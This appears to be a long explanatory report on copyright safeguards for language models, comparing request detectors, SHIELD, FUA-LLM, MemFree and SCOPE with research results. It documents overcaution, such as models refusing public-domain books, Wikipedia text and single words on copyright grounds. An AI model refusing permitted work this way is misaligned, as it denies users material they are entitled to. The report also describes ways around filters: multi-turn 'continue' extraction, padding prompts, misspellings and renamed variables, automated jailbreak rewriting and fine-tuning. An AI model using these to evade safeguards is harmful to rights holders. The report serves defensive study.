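Someone trying to fool a copyright detector could add unrelated text to move the prompt away from the stored examples, such as by burying a request for lyrics in a long message about planning a party. The study did not test this, but the same instability that let a few terms move a prompt towards a topic could let a few sentences move it away. Comparing each sentence separately would help, but it would require more comparisons and create more chances for a false match.

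The researchers also translated 34 unrelated prompts into English and ran them through the filters, which they had built only from Japanese text. The centroid filters refused between 79 and 100 percent of them, depending on the embedding model. The embeddings could be capturing meaning across languages. A simpler explanation is that an embedding model that handles English badly might place every English prompt far from the Japanese centroid, whatever its meaning. The Japanese BERT model, which wasn't designed for English, refused all 34.

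A copyright detector has to place a French request for the "paroles" of a song close to an English example that mentions "lyrics". A good multilingual embedding model may well do this, which would fix one of the failures in the ten-prompt example. An operator would have to test this in each language, using both requests for copyrighted material and lawful prompts about the same works.

### Requests spread over several messages

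A user can ask about the theme song of Rocky III, then ask how the first verse begins, and then keep asking "and the next line?" until the song is complete. No message after the first identifies the song. Ahmed and colleagues similarly extracted most of a Harry Potter novel by repeatedly asking the model to continue.

GLiGuard classifies each prompt separately, so it can't connect "and the next line?" to earlier messages. Its list of jailbreak techniques includes gradual escalation over several messages, which GLiGuard can detect only if an operator gives it the whole conversation. In testing, some of the prompts counted as misses were fragments such as "Yes, that is the one", which annotators had labelled unsafe after reading the full conversation.

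Including the earlier messages gives the detector the information it needs but can create false positives. A user might ask for a full set of lyrics, accept a refusal, and then ask what year the song came out. A detector that reads everything at once has to recognise that the purpose has changed. This is especially difficult for an embedding detector, because one embedding has to represent both requests.

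### Cost and delay

Longer inputs also take more time. On one Nvidia A100 graphics processor, GLiGuard took 26 milliseconds to classify a text of 64 tokens and 73 milliseconds for one of 1,024. Qwen3Guard, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, took between 423 and 486 milliseconds. It is slower partly because it generates its label one token at a time, while GLiGuard scores all possible labels at once. Both are far slower than a keyword filter.

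Embedding detectors vary widely in speed. Gemma 2, the embedding model that best withstood added keywords, usually took about ten times as long as Sentence-BERT on the researchers' laptop. A half-second delay may be acceptable before a long answer, but a provider with hundreds of millions of users also has to pay for the processors that run the detector.

Many operators reduce computation by running a fast filter first and sending only the uncertain prompts to a slower one. With the rates from the test by He and colleagues, the embedding detector would flag about 5,229 of the 100,000 prompts in the earlier example, and the language model would examine only those. If the two detectors made their mistakes independently, the language model would confirm about 855 of the 1,000 copyright-seeking requests and wrongly flag only about 143 other prompts. About 86 percent of the final flags would then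 be right, compared with 22 percent for the language model alone. In practice, both detectors would probably misclassify the same prompts, so more false flags would remain. The combination would also miss about 80 requests that the language model would have caught by itself.

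## Deciding whether the requested material may be given

A chatbot that recognises a request for song lyrics must still decide whether to refuse it. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the lyrics to a song. The model should decline to provide the full lyrics and offer to analyse the song's themes instead. OpenAI describes the song as "not in the public domain" in the example's title, but the user's prompt does not include this information. A user could ask for the lyrics to "Jingle Bells" (1857) in the same words, and the model should then provide the lyrics.

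### When copying is lawful

The age of a work often decides whether it may be given, but the rules are easy to get wrong. In January 2025, *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) gave 1929 as the latest year from which all American books were in the public domain. That year moves forward by one every January, so in 2026 it was 1930. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues gave the year as 1923, which was right in 2019 but five years out of date when they published in 2024. A model that learned the rule from old web pages could make the same mistake.

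An American book published between 1929 and 1964 may be in the public domain if its owner did not renew the copyright. The New York Public Library has digitised the renewal records, but scanning errors, inconsistent identification numbers and wrongly completed forms make them difficult to use. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* describes using a language model to extract the details, and estimates that errors in this step would wrongly place about 380 of 424,059 books in the public domain. That error rate is low, but it took a dedicated project on one kind of work in one country.

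Copyright can also expire in one country before another. E. M. Forster's *A Passage to India* (1924) is in the public domain in the United States, but it remains in copyright in Britain until the end of 2040, 70 years after Forster's death. It is one of 20 books that Liu and colleagues selected because their status varied by country. GPT-4o refused 80 percent of direct requests for these books. The researchers suggest restricting answers by location, as Netflix does with films. The service would have to get the location from the user's account or connection, because the prompt seldom includes it.

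New translations and editions can have their own copyright. Someone who asks for the opening of the *Odyssey* may want Alexander Pope's translation from the 1720s or Emily Wilson's from 2017, and only Pope's is free to copy.

Even when a work is under copyright, the law may allow a particular use, such as quotation in a review or a parody. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) tested automated evaluators for several of these exceptions in European law. After further training, the models often copied fragments of the source text verbatim, and the quotation score rose because the fragments appeared within a narrative. A lawful quotation normally needs a purpose, such as criticism, so wording copied into a story could pass this check without being a lawful quotation.

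### Refusals of works that anyone may copy

Liu and colleagues measured overblocking with 100 classic books and a set of famous English poems, all in the public domain. The table compares refusals of requests for these works with refusals of requests for the protected books and lyrics. Each figure averages the results for direct requests and for prompts that contained only the opening of the work.

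| Model | Protected books | Public-domain books | Protected lyrics | Public-domain poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75% | 75% | 87% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 2% | 58.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10% | 3.5% | 48% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 17% | 2.5% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 4% | 3% | 1.5% |

Claude 3 Haiku refused requests for protected and public-domain books at the same rate, so a refusal did not indicate whether a book was protected. It once declined to give the first 1,000 words of *A Tale of Two Cities* (1859), saying that would copy "copyrighted material", and offered a summary instead. GPT-4o distinguished the two groups much better but still missed about half of the prompts for protected books.

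Gemini 1.5 Pro refused requests for public-domain books more often than requests for protected ones. A Google filter for recited text may have caused this, because blocked answers counted as refusals. The model copied longer runs of text from the public-domain books, 10.6 words on average compared with 6.6 from the protected ones, so such a filter would have had more to block.

Some newer models have refused to identify even one word of a book. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. Fifty asked for a particular word from a well-known text, such as the fifth word of chapter seven of *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets*. The models only had to choose one of four options, yet these fifty questions accounted for most of the refusals. Most refusals to identify a word cited copyright.

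GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, gave no usable answer to 18.7 percent of the 200 questions, compared with about 12 percent for GPT-5 Mini and 2 to 4 percent for the full GPT-5, depending on how much reasoning it did. These figures include both refusals and answers that the researchers could not interpret. The Claude and Gemini 3.1 models almost never refused. Anthropic's models refused far less often here than Claude 3 Haiku did in 2024, but choosing one word is a much smaller request than reciting a page of Dickens.

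Models have also refused, on copyright grounds, to repeat openly licensed text that was already in the prompt. In the summer of 2025, Dai, Lurie and colleagues sent several models the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages with the instruction "repeat after me" (*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, 2025). Wikipedia's licences allow anyone to copy its text with attribution. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat 3.9 percent of the pages on average, and GPT-5 refused 1.2 percent.

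Dai and colleagues gave no separate count of copyright refusals. About 70 percent of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the page, and GPT-5 refused only about 37 pages per round for any reason, so copyright refusals must have been rare, but they were clear mistakes. The models were also inconsistent. GPT-4.1 repeated 173 of the pages on some occasions and refused them on others.

OpenAI's Model Spec is more permissive about text that users supply. Models should generally agree to translate, summarise or reformat it, and should assume the user has the necessary rights.

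### Looking up the work before answering

Liu and colleagues' SHIELD study also introduces a defence of the same name. The defence finds the work a prompt refers to, looks up its copyright status and then gives the model instructions.

To find the work, SHIELD uses n-gram models. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. An n-gram model of a book estimates how likely each word is to follow the $n-1$ words before it, based only on that book. It assigns a text $T$ of $m$ words the probability

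$$P_c(T) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P_c(w_i \mid w_{i-n+1}, \ldots, w_{i-1})$$

Here $c$ is the protected work and $w_i$ is the $i$-th word of the text. Suppose the entire work is "the lamp in the hall burned low until the morning". If $n$ is 2, the model uses one preceding word. "Lamp", "hall" and "morning" each follow "the" once, so the probability of "hall" after "the" is 1/3. If $n$ is 3, the model uses two preceding words. Only "hall" follows "in the", so its probability is 1. If a prompt has "bright" in place of "low", the probability of "bright" is 0, which makes the product 0 for any passage that includes it.

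SHIELD uses runs of ten tokens. Nine tokens from a book nearly always determine the next one, so the next token's probability is close to 1 in a copied passage and 0 in most other text. The detector registers a match when five consecutive tokens pass the probability threshold of 0.5. The five overlapping runs cover 14 tokens, so in practice this is close to a search for about ten copied words in a row. The detector also searches for the work's title and author, because a direct request usually contains none of the work's text.

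SHIELD next looks up the work's copyright status. If Project Gutenberg, a free library of public-domain books, has the work, SHIELD treats it as free to copy. Otherwise it queries Perplexity AI, a language model with web search, to find out whether the work is under copyright, and stores the answer. Liu and colleagues found no public database that lists the copyright status of every text. The US Copyright Office's catalogue, for example, lists registrations and does not clearly separate original works from later editions.

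This lookup does not specify a country. Project Gutenberg checks copyright under American law, so SHIELD could release *A Passage to India* to a reader in Britain, where the novel is still under copyright. A separate lookup is still better than relying on the model to check, because the AI agents tested by Hui and colleagues chose restricted pictures substantially more often than people did when told to respect intellectual property.

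If the work is under copyright, SHIELD adds an instruction and five examples to the prompt. The examples are all about the first Harry Potter novel. In two, the user asks for the first line or pastes part of the opening, and the model refuses. In the other three, the user asks for the author, Harry's best friend or the name of his school, and the model answers. Liu and colleagues intend the model to provide summaries too, though no example shows one. The instruction forbids verbatim copying "to any extent", which rules out even a one-sentence quotation for a review.

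SHIELD therefore uses surface matching to find the work and the model to interpret what the request means. This corrects one failure of the three-title keyword filter. The question of who owns the lyrics of "Eye of the Tiger" would still match the title, but the model could then answer it. SHIELD would still miss the Rocky III prompt, which an embedding detector might catch.

SHIELD can also check the prompt together with the model's answer. If the model responded to the Rocky III prompt with the actual lyrics, the detector would find them and the model would write a second answer with the instruction. Liu and colleagues checked only the prompt in their main tests and included the answer when they tested jailbreaks. On protected books, Llama 3 took 57 percent longer per request when the answer was checked too than with no defence, because it often had to write two answers. When only the prompt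 was checked, it took 57 percent less time than with no defence, because refusals are short. The researchers suggest checking the answer as the model writes it, but did not build this version.

### How well SHIELD worked

With SHIELD, six of the eight models refused at least 95 percent of the prompts for protected books. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused 92 percent and Llama 2 refused 79 percent. The longest passage GPT-4o copied from a book fell from 119 words to 6. SHIELD also raised Llama 3's refusal rate for jailbreak prompts from 14 to 97 percent. It was less reliable for lyrics, and Llama 2 still copied 45 consecutive words of one song.

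Liu and colleagues compared SHIELD with MemFree, which stops a model from choosing tokens that would extend a run of copied text. With MemFree, the average run of words that Llama 3 copied from a book fell from 7.8 to 3.3, but the model rarely refused and instead invented text. In one answer, it presented a made-up opening as the first 100 words of *Harry Potter*. A refusal is better for the user, who might otherwise quote the invented text as J. K. Rowling's.

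These tests favoured SHIELD because the detector's database consisted of the protected works the researchers had collected for the study. A real service would receive requests for works missing from its database, and SHIELD would not detect them.

The results for public-domain works need similar caution, because those works were apparently not in the database. Liu and colleagues conclude that SHIELD causes no further overblocking, since refusals and copied text were exactly the same with and without it. But if the works were missing from the database, the detector would have found nothing, and the test would not show how often the lookup gets a work's status wrong.

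Wrongly marking public-domain books as copyrighted would cause many unnecessary refusals. When the researchers gave the copyright instruction for every public-domain book, Llama 2 refused 64 percent of the prompts, Llama 3 refused 96 percent and Mistral refused all of them. The models did not correct the instruction's false statement that these books were under copyright.

SHIELD also cannot undo refusals that a model has already learned, so Claude 3 Haiku still refused 75 percent of the prompts for public-domain books. To reduce such refusals, Liu and colleagues tried an automated jailbreak that uses another language model to rewrite a prompt until the refusing model complies. It lowered Claude's refusals of direct requests for public-domain books from 100 to 15 percent. It also lowered refusals for protected books from 100 to 22 percent, so a provider could safely use it only after establishing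 a work's copyright status.

*Nine Ways to Break Copyright Law and Why Our LLM Won't* (Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which SHIELD identified the wrong book. A user asked for the first 100 words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and Llama 3 with SHIELD refused because *A Brief History of Time* was under copyright. Stephen Hawking's book comes first in SHIELD's alphabetical list of protected books, so the later researchers may have set up the software incorrectly. The refusal was still correct, but if the detector had mistakenly picked a public-domain book, the lookup could have cleared the request.

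### Training a model to offer something lawful

Sen Sharma and colleagues built their own system, FUA-LLM (Fair Use Aligned Language Models), to provide a useful answer where SHIELD would refuse. With intellectual property lawyers, they identified nine kinds of risky request:

- new content with a similar plot
- alternative endings
- copies of software code or algorithms
- fan fiction
- translations
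- summaries detailed enough to replace the original
- verbatim excerpts
- imitations of a style that include protected content
- compilations of several works

A detector for copied words would miss many of these. A translation of a novel, for example, may share no sequence of words with the original.

The researchers first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 252 American fair use cases, then used OpenAI models to write 9,000 prompts across the nine categories. The model trained on court cases and an ordinary model each answered every prompt, and lawyers used the four fair use factors to choose the better answer. The final training step, direct preference optimisation, made the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones.

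When a prompt arrives, one program checks whether it concerns a copyrighted work, and another searches the web for the work's copyright status. Only prompts that appear to involve protected material go to the specially trained model, and an ordinary model answers the rest. The extra steps cause some delay, and the operator has to run two models.

Sen Sharma and colleagues compared the systems on three base models. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

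| System | Copied run (words) | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 7.20 | 0.02 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 5.57 | 0.05 |
| MemFree | 3.36 | 0.13 |
| SHIELD | 2.06 | 0.04 |
| FUA-LLM | 3.28 | 0.37 |

The difference in copying between SHIELD and FUA-LLM is too small to matter, since runs this short can be coincidences. The difference in usefulness is much larger, but Sen Sharma and colleagues devised that measure themselves:

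$$U = \alpha H - \beta R$$

$H$ is a helpfulness score from 0 to 1, and $R$ is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the answer infringes copyright. The person using the measure chooses the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and this choice can reverse the ranking of two answers. In an invented example, a refusal has a helpfulness of 0.1 and a risk of 0.02, and a fuller answer has a helpfulness of 0.7 and a risk of 0.3. If both weights are 1, the refusal scores 0.08 and the fuller answer scores 0.4. If $\beta$ is 3 instead, the refusal scores 0.04 and the fuller answer scores −0.2. A company that mainly fears lawsuits could reasonably choose the second weighting.

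FUA-LLM's advantage was not uniform either. In a separate test that used only the opening of a work, SHIELD scored 0.34 for usefulness on Llama and FUA-LLM scored 0.28, though FUA-LLM did much better on the other two base models. Copyright experts rated FUA-LLM's answers 8.1 out of 10 on average for being both lawful and helpful. The published ratings do not include SHIELD's answers, so they don't show which system the experts would have preferred.

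The sample answers show problems that are not visible in the averages. A student asked for the first stanza of Shelley's "Ode to the West Wind" (1820) to quote in an essay. FUA-LLM refused, saying the poem "enjoys strong copyright protection", and suggested looking for a public-domain version. The poem is in the public domain, so the web search should have stopped the prompt from reaching the specially trained model. Either the search failed or the researchers did not use it for this example. The model had learned to argue about fair use, which matters only if a work is still under copyright.

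In another example, a user wanted the chorus of Adele's "Someone Like You" for a letter to a friend. FUA-LLM declined and suggested its own paragraph, which quoted a line as part of the chorus that is not in the song. The answer avoided copying the lyrics, but the user could have sent the friend an invented quotation.

### Refusing or offering an alternative

When a user asks for full lyrics or whole chapters, a refusal takes little compute to generate, contains almost no protected text, and can't include a false quotation or a summary detailed enough to replace the book. But many people who ask for protected text could lawfully have part of what they want, such as an explanation of the passage. Dai and colleagues cite research in which users generally preferred refusals that gave an explanation and other options. A model can refuse and still help, as in OpenAI's example, where it declines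 to print the lyrics but offers an analysis.

An alternative, such as a summary, is much less helpful to someone who is entitled to the text. The student can't quote Shelley from a summary. A polite and informative answer that withholds the stanza is still overblocking, but a judge who also assumed that the poem was under copyright could give it a high usefulness score.

The user's stated purpose is a weak basis for the decision. Many of FUA-LLM's sample prompts mention an essay, a research paper or a letter, and anyone can add "for school" to a request. A provider could instead limit the length of quotations, allowing every user a sentence or two from a novel. That would help the reviewer, for whom SHIELD's instruction makes no exception, but it could also allow most of a song's chorus.

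Any fixed rule of this kind will sometimes be wrong. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) quotes four critics of mathematical approaches to copyright, who argue that such filters can block public-domain works, unprotected ideas and fair use. The paper agrees that no formula can capture all of copyright law and concludes that "we must choose how to err". Providers have a reason to err towards refusal, because releasing a protected chapter is more likely to lead to a lawsuit than withholding a public-domain one. Dai and colleagues use the term "collateral censorship" for companies' suppression of lawful speech to avoid liability.

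Some of these errors are easy to avoid. For users in the United States, finding *A Tale of Two Cities* in Project Gutenberg would be good evidence that a model is allowed to recite it, whatever the user wants it for. The provider would also have to train the model to act on that evidence, since Claude 3 Haiku's refusals did not depend on whether a book was under copyright.

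## Checking the answer when the request does not reveal the intent

SHIELD must identify a work before it can look up the work's copyright status, and many prompts contain nothing that identifies one. Some consist only of the word "continue". Others ask for a new song, and music publishers allege that Claude can respond to such requests with existing lyrics. Even a detector that interpreted these prompts perfectly would have no reason to flag them, so a provider has to check what the model writes.

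### Scoring the text itself

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tests how easily attackers can make models misbehave. It includes 100 tasks that ask for the text of copyrighted books or songs. For most other tasks, such as writing malicious software, an attack succeeds if the model clearly tries to comply, even if the software doesn't work. For the copyright tasks, the researchers found it unusually hard to judge whether a model was trying, because a failed attempt to recite a book can look much like new writing inspired by it. They therefore counted these attacks as successful only if the protected text appeared in the answer.

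Mazeika and colleagues divided each work into overlapping chunks and ran the chunks through a hash function, which turns a piece of text into a number. They did the same with the model's answer and compared the results to find copied text. They published only the hashes, so other researchers can run the test without receiving copies of the books.

An ordinary hash changes completely if one letter changes, so they used MinHash, which also catches near matches. MinHash breaks each text into small pieces and estimates how many of the pieces two texts share. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of pieces, the overlap is

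$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The top of the fraction counts the pieces found in both texts, and the bottom counts the distinct pieces found in either. For example, "the lamp in the hall burned low until the morning" and a copy with "bright" in place of "low" each have eight runs of three words. They share five of the 11 distinct runs, so the overlap is 5/11, or 0.45. Changing one word in the middle of a 100-word passage would leave an overlap of about 0.94.

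MinHash estimates $J$ without comparing the full sets. It applies a hash function to every piece and keeps the smallest number from each text. The two smallest numbers match with probability $J$, so the fraction of matches across 100 different hash functions is a good estimate of $J$.

Attacks succeeded less often on the copyright tasks than on the others, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to the stricter standard. Success on these tasks also rose in the largest models, probably because smaller ones couldn't reproduce the works. A low score can therefore mean that a model has a good safeguard or just that it hasn't memorized the works. The score would also miss a translation of a work.

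### Blocking copied runs as the model writes

*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) presents MemFree, the token-blocking method used as a comparison for SHIELD. The operator first splits the protected texts into n-grams, or runs of n tokens, and stores them in a Bloom filter, a compact table for checking whether an item is in a set. The filter never misses a stored n-gram, but it occasionally reports a match for one that was not stored. For an 800-gigabyte collection of training text, a filter for ten-token runs took up 40.5 gigabytes, or 1.6 gigabytes if it held only repeated runs.

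For each token the model proposes, a program checks whether the filter contains the sequence formed by the previous $n-1$ tokens and that token. If it does, the program sets the token's probability to zero, so the model never has to restart its answer.

Suppose the operator protects the sentence about the lamp and blocks runs of four words. The model writes "the lamp in", and the program rejects "the" because it would complete a stored run. The model writes "that" instead. It can then follow the original for three more words, "hall burned low", before the program rejects "until" and the model writes "till". The result, "the lamp in that hall burned low till the morning", shares no run of four words with the original, but eight of its ten words are the same.

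MemFree made the answers of several GPT-Neo models much less similar to their training text on average. But the models sometimes got past the filter without being prompted to, by misspelling a word, changing the spacing or writing "&" for "and". When the filter checked runs of ten tokens, one such change in every ten tokens was enough to get past it.

GitHub Copilot had a comparable filter, which blocked suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. With the filter on, Copilot would not complete the Quake III Arena function whose name was on its list of banned words. When Ippolito and colleagues gave the variables French names, Copilot completed the function, also with French names. A French programmer could name variables this way without trying to avoid the filter.

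When Liu and colleagues used MemFree with Llama 3, forced changes also produced a partly invented opening of *Harry Potter*. The text had the Dursleys' address and Mr Dursley's job right but described him as bald and changed what the couple were proud of.

Blocking only long runs lets more copying through, while blocking short ones also catches common phrases. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, tried runs of 6, 12 and 24 and chose 6 because it reduced copying the most. They also asked Llama 2 factual questions about news articles, with each article in the prompt. MemFree lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy score from 53.9 to 47.3 for articles on the blocklist, and from 55.8 to 53.9 for other news articles. The filter can block a person's name and full title, even though there may be only one natural way to give them.

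MemFree slowed the models by only 1 to 8 percent, but its effect on copying was inconsistent. Wei and colleagues measured this effect by win rate, the probability that a method's answer is less similar to the original than the answer from another randomly chosen method. When the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 had the news articles in its prompt, MemFree had a win rate of 62.8 percent, compared with 28.4 percent for a standing instruction not to violate copyright. When the smaller model had memorized the articles, the instruction had a win rate of 54.1 percent and MemFree 24.8 percent, only slightly above the 19.6 percent for no safeguard.

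### Suppressing features inside the model

MemFree can only detect text that is in its filter. In *SCOPE*, Zhang, Hu and Wan (2025) tried to do without a filter by changing the model's internal activity as it generates text.

At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Each number usually helps represent many unrelated concepts, so switching it off would have unpredictable effects. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that translates the hidden state into a much longer list. It is trained to keep most entries in this list at zero while still being able to reconstruct the original state. Each entry, or feature, then tends to correspond to one recognisable concept, such as bold text or dialogue.

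To find features associated with protected text, Zhang and colleagues ran two collections through the model. One contained the news articles or book chapters to protect, and the other contained 15,000 questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. They gave each feature $i$ a score:

$$Q(i) = \Pr\left[z_i(x_{\text{protected}}) > z_i(x_{\text{general}})\right]$$

Here $z_i(x)$ is the feature's highest activation anywhere in text $x$, and the two texts are chosen at random, one from each collection. In a made-up example, a feature reaches 9, 7 and 2 on three protected texts and 3, 1 and 0 on three exam questions. The protected text has the higher value in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the score is 0.89. A feature that tends to activate equally strongly on both collections would score about 0.5.

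SCOPE selects the 1,000 features with the highest scores. As the model writes each token, SCOPE sets any of these features to zero if its activation is above a threshold. It then converts the list back into a hidden state, and the model continues from there.

Zhang and colleagues tested Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion) on material from Wei and colleagues' benchmark. They gave each model the first 200 tokens of a passage and compared its continuation with the 200 tokens that followed in the original. The table shows average win rates.

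| Method | News, Gemma 2 | News, Llama 3 | Books, Gemma 2 | Books, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 12.9% | 16.3% | 6.8% | 8.7% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 25.3% | 24.7% | 28.0% | 21.4% |
| Random noise in word choice | 46.9% | 41.2% | 56.1% | 58.2% |
| MemFree | 64.5% | 64.3% | 49.0% | 54.8% |
| R-CAD | 64.1% | 66.9% | 63.3% | 63.5% |
| SCOPE | 71.7% | 70.2% | 70.9% | 68.5% |

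R-CAD retrieves the protected passage and lowers the probability of the words that passage would lead the model to produce. This requires extra computation for every token, and R-CAD ran at about half the normal speed in tests by Wei and colleagues.

SCOPE beat the best alternative by 3 to 8 points and did little damage to the models' general ability. It lowered Gemma's accuracy on MMLU from 67.3 to 66.7 percent, while random noise lowered it to 46.1 percent. Suppressing more features reduced copying further but did more damage to general ability. In a test on books, doubling the number of features from 1,000 to 2,000 raised the win rate from 68.5 to 72.5 percent and lowered MMLU accuracy from 63.1 to 57.9 percent.

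These win rates only rank the methods against one another, so a provider could not tell from them whether the passages SCOPE still let the models copy were a few words long or a few paragraphs.

SCOPE, which Zhang and colleagues describe as semantic, acts on concepts in the model's hidden state and does not judge the meaning of the request. It therefore treats a student, a reviewer and a pirate the same way. This could help with a prompt like "continue", which reveals nothing about the user's purpose, but it also means that SCOPE cannot make an exception for someone entitled to the text.

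The suppressed features probably have little to do with copyright. The method compared stories and news reports with exam questions, and the features it found for books represented things like dialogue and plot transitions, which also appear in public-domain novels such as *Frankenstein*. Copyright status depends on dates and ownership, which don't appear in a novel's prose. Zhang and colleagues also say that they used no actual copyrighted material, only public datasets that simulated it, so the features could not have separated protected novels from public-domain ones.

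The researchers give two arguments that SCOPE does more than suppress a type of writing. First, the models could still answer questions about other news articles and summarise other chapters nearly as well as before. Second, doubling the features' strength instead of suppressing them lowered the win rate on books from 8.7 to 4.1 percent, which suggests that the features contribute to copying. But a model can summarise a chapter without writing any dialogue, so a better test would ask it for an original short story, or for a page of a public-domain novel, with the features suppressed.

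### Ordinary tasks that end in copying

An AI agent can infringe copyright by choosing a file, without writing any protected text. The Copyright-Bench tasks never asked for a restricted picture. Hui and colleagues tested neutral, copyright-aware and dismissive versions of each task, as well as an urgent version that did not mention copyright. The table shows how often the agents chose a restricted picture, averaged over the three kinds of task. Each agent attempted each combination of task and instruction 240 times.

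| | Neutral | Copyright-aware | Urgent | Dismissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 38% | 11% | 40% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 10% | 42% | 23% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 13% | 43% | 26% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45% | 19% | 48% | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| People | 36% | 2% | 36% | 48% |

Half of the 200 pictures were restricted, so choosing at random would give a rate of 50 percent. With the neutral instruction, Llama 4 Scout did no better than chance, and even Claude was only 12 points better. Urgency alone raised the rates of all 11 models by about 2 to 4 points.

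The human figures come from 176 people recruited online, who saw the same pictures on a web page and could click on one to read its copyright notice. Hui and colleagues did not tell them beforehand that the study was about copyright. Judging from the published rates, only about 15 people did each combination of task and instruction. About 45 in total received the copyright-aware instruction, and one of them chose a restricted picture. With that instruction, the gap between people and Llama 4 Scout is too large to be due to chance, but the gap between people and the best two models could be due to chance.

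No prompt detector could have prevented these choices without blocking the task itself, since the same neutral prompt led to a restricted picture in some runs and a free one in others. A simple program could have checked the agent's choice by reading the file's copyright notice before accepting the picture. This check would not have worked in another version of the test, where the researchers removed the notices and many models chose restricted pictures substantially more often.

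### Fine-tuning and the recall of books

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model for a particular job by training it further on a smaller set of examples. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a study from March 2026, tested 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors and found that fine-tuning can make a model reproduce memorized text, word for word, that it otherwise withholds. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never copied more than 26 words in a row. Afterwards, the models reproduced as much as 85 to 90 percent of some books, including single passages of more than 460 words. They also reproduced books by authors whose work was not in the fine-tuning data.

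The highest percentages need some care because they count every run of at least five matching words, collected from 100 answers for each part of a book, and short runs are weak evidence of memorization. In the tests on authors outside the fine-tuning data, 77 percent of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words, and 6 percent were in runs of 50 or more. But the results varied greatly between books, and for one novel, runs of at least 50 words covered 69 percent of the text.

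The prompts in these tests looked like ordinary creative-writing requests and did not include passages from the books. A trained refusal offers little protection here, because fine-tuning alters the same weights that produce the refusal. An output filter runs outside the model, so it still works after fine-tuning. The study attributes some of Gemini's lower scores to such filters. With an open-weight model, whoever runs the fine-tuned version decides whether to use a filter.

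### Request checks and answer checks compared

| | Check on the request | Check on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before the model writes anything | While the model writes, or after it finishes |
| Cost | A refusal saves the cost of a full answer | The provider pays for text it may then block |
| Paraphrase | Semantic detection can recognise a reworded request | Word matching misses heavily reworded or translated text |
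| Reference texts | Not always necessary | Usually necessary |
| Lawful quotation | The length of the quotation is still unknown | The quotation and the text around it are visible |

Chatbots usually display an answer as the model writes it. A filter that waits for the complete answer has to delay the display or remove text the user has already read. A provider could instead hold back the latest 50 tokens, so that the filter could catch a copied passage of that length before any of it appeared. The user would notice only a short delay at the start.

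A user who rewords a request still wants the same lyrics, so a check on requests should catch the new wording. But if the model rewords the lyrics, its answer may no longer infringe, so a check on answers should let a loose summary through. Comparing the meaning of the answer with the original would catch translations, but it would also flag lawful summaries. The tests of SCOPE share this weakness because one of their measures penalises any answer whose meaning is close to the original.

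A request check can refuse "give me the full lyrics" for a song it has no record of, though it may also refuse requests for songs in the public domain. An answer check based on matching needs a copy of every work it protects, and the provider may have no licence for those copies. Publishers could help by supplying hashes instead of texts, as Mazeika and colleagues did for their test. SCOPE needs no index while it runs, but its developers still needed examples of the protected text to choose the features.

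Answer checks have the clearest advantage with quotations. A reviewer and a pirate might both ask about the opening of a novel, and only the answer shows whether the model quoted one sentence and discussed it or copied the whole chapter. A filter that blocks long verbatim passages would allow the first answer and stop the second. MemFree would be a poor choice because, with a limit of ten tokens, it would alter most quoted sentences, and the reviewer could publish a misquotation. Stopping the answer or replacing the passage with a short notice would at least avoid misquoting the author.

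A length limit also has to cover the whole conversation. If a filter allows 50 words per answer, a user who keeps typing "continue" can collect a 300-word song in six answers without breaking the limit. The provider would need to keep a running total for each work and decide how long to keep it, since the user could open a new conversation and ask for the next verse.
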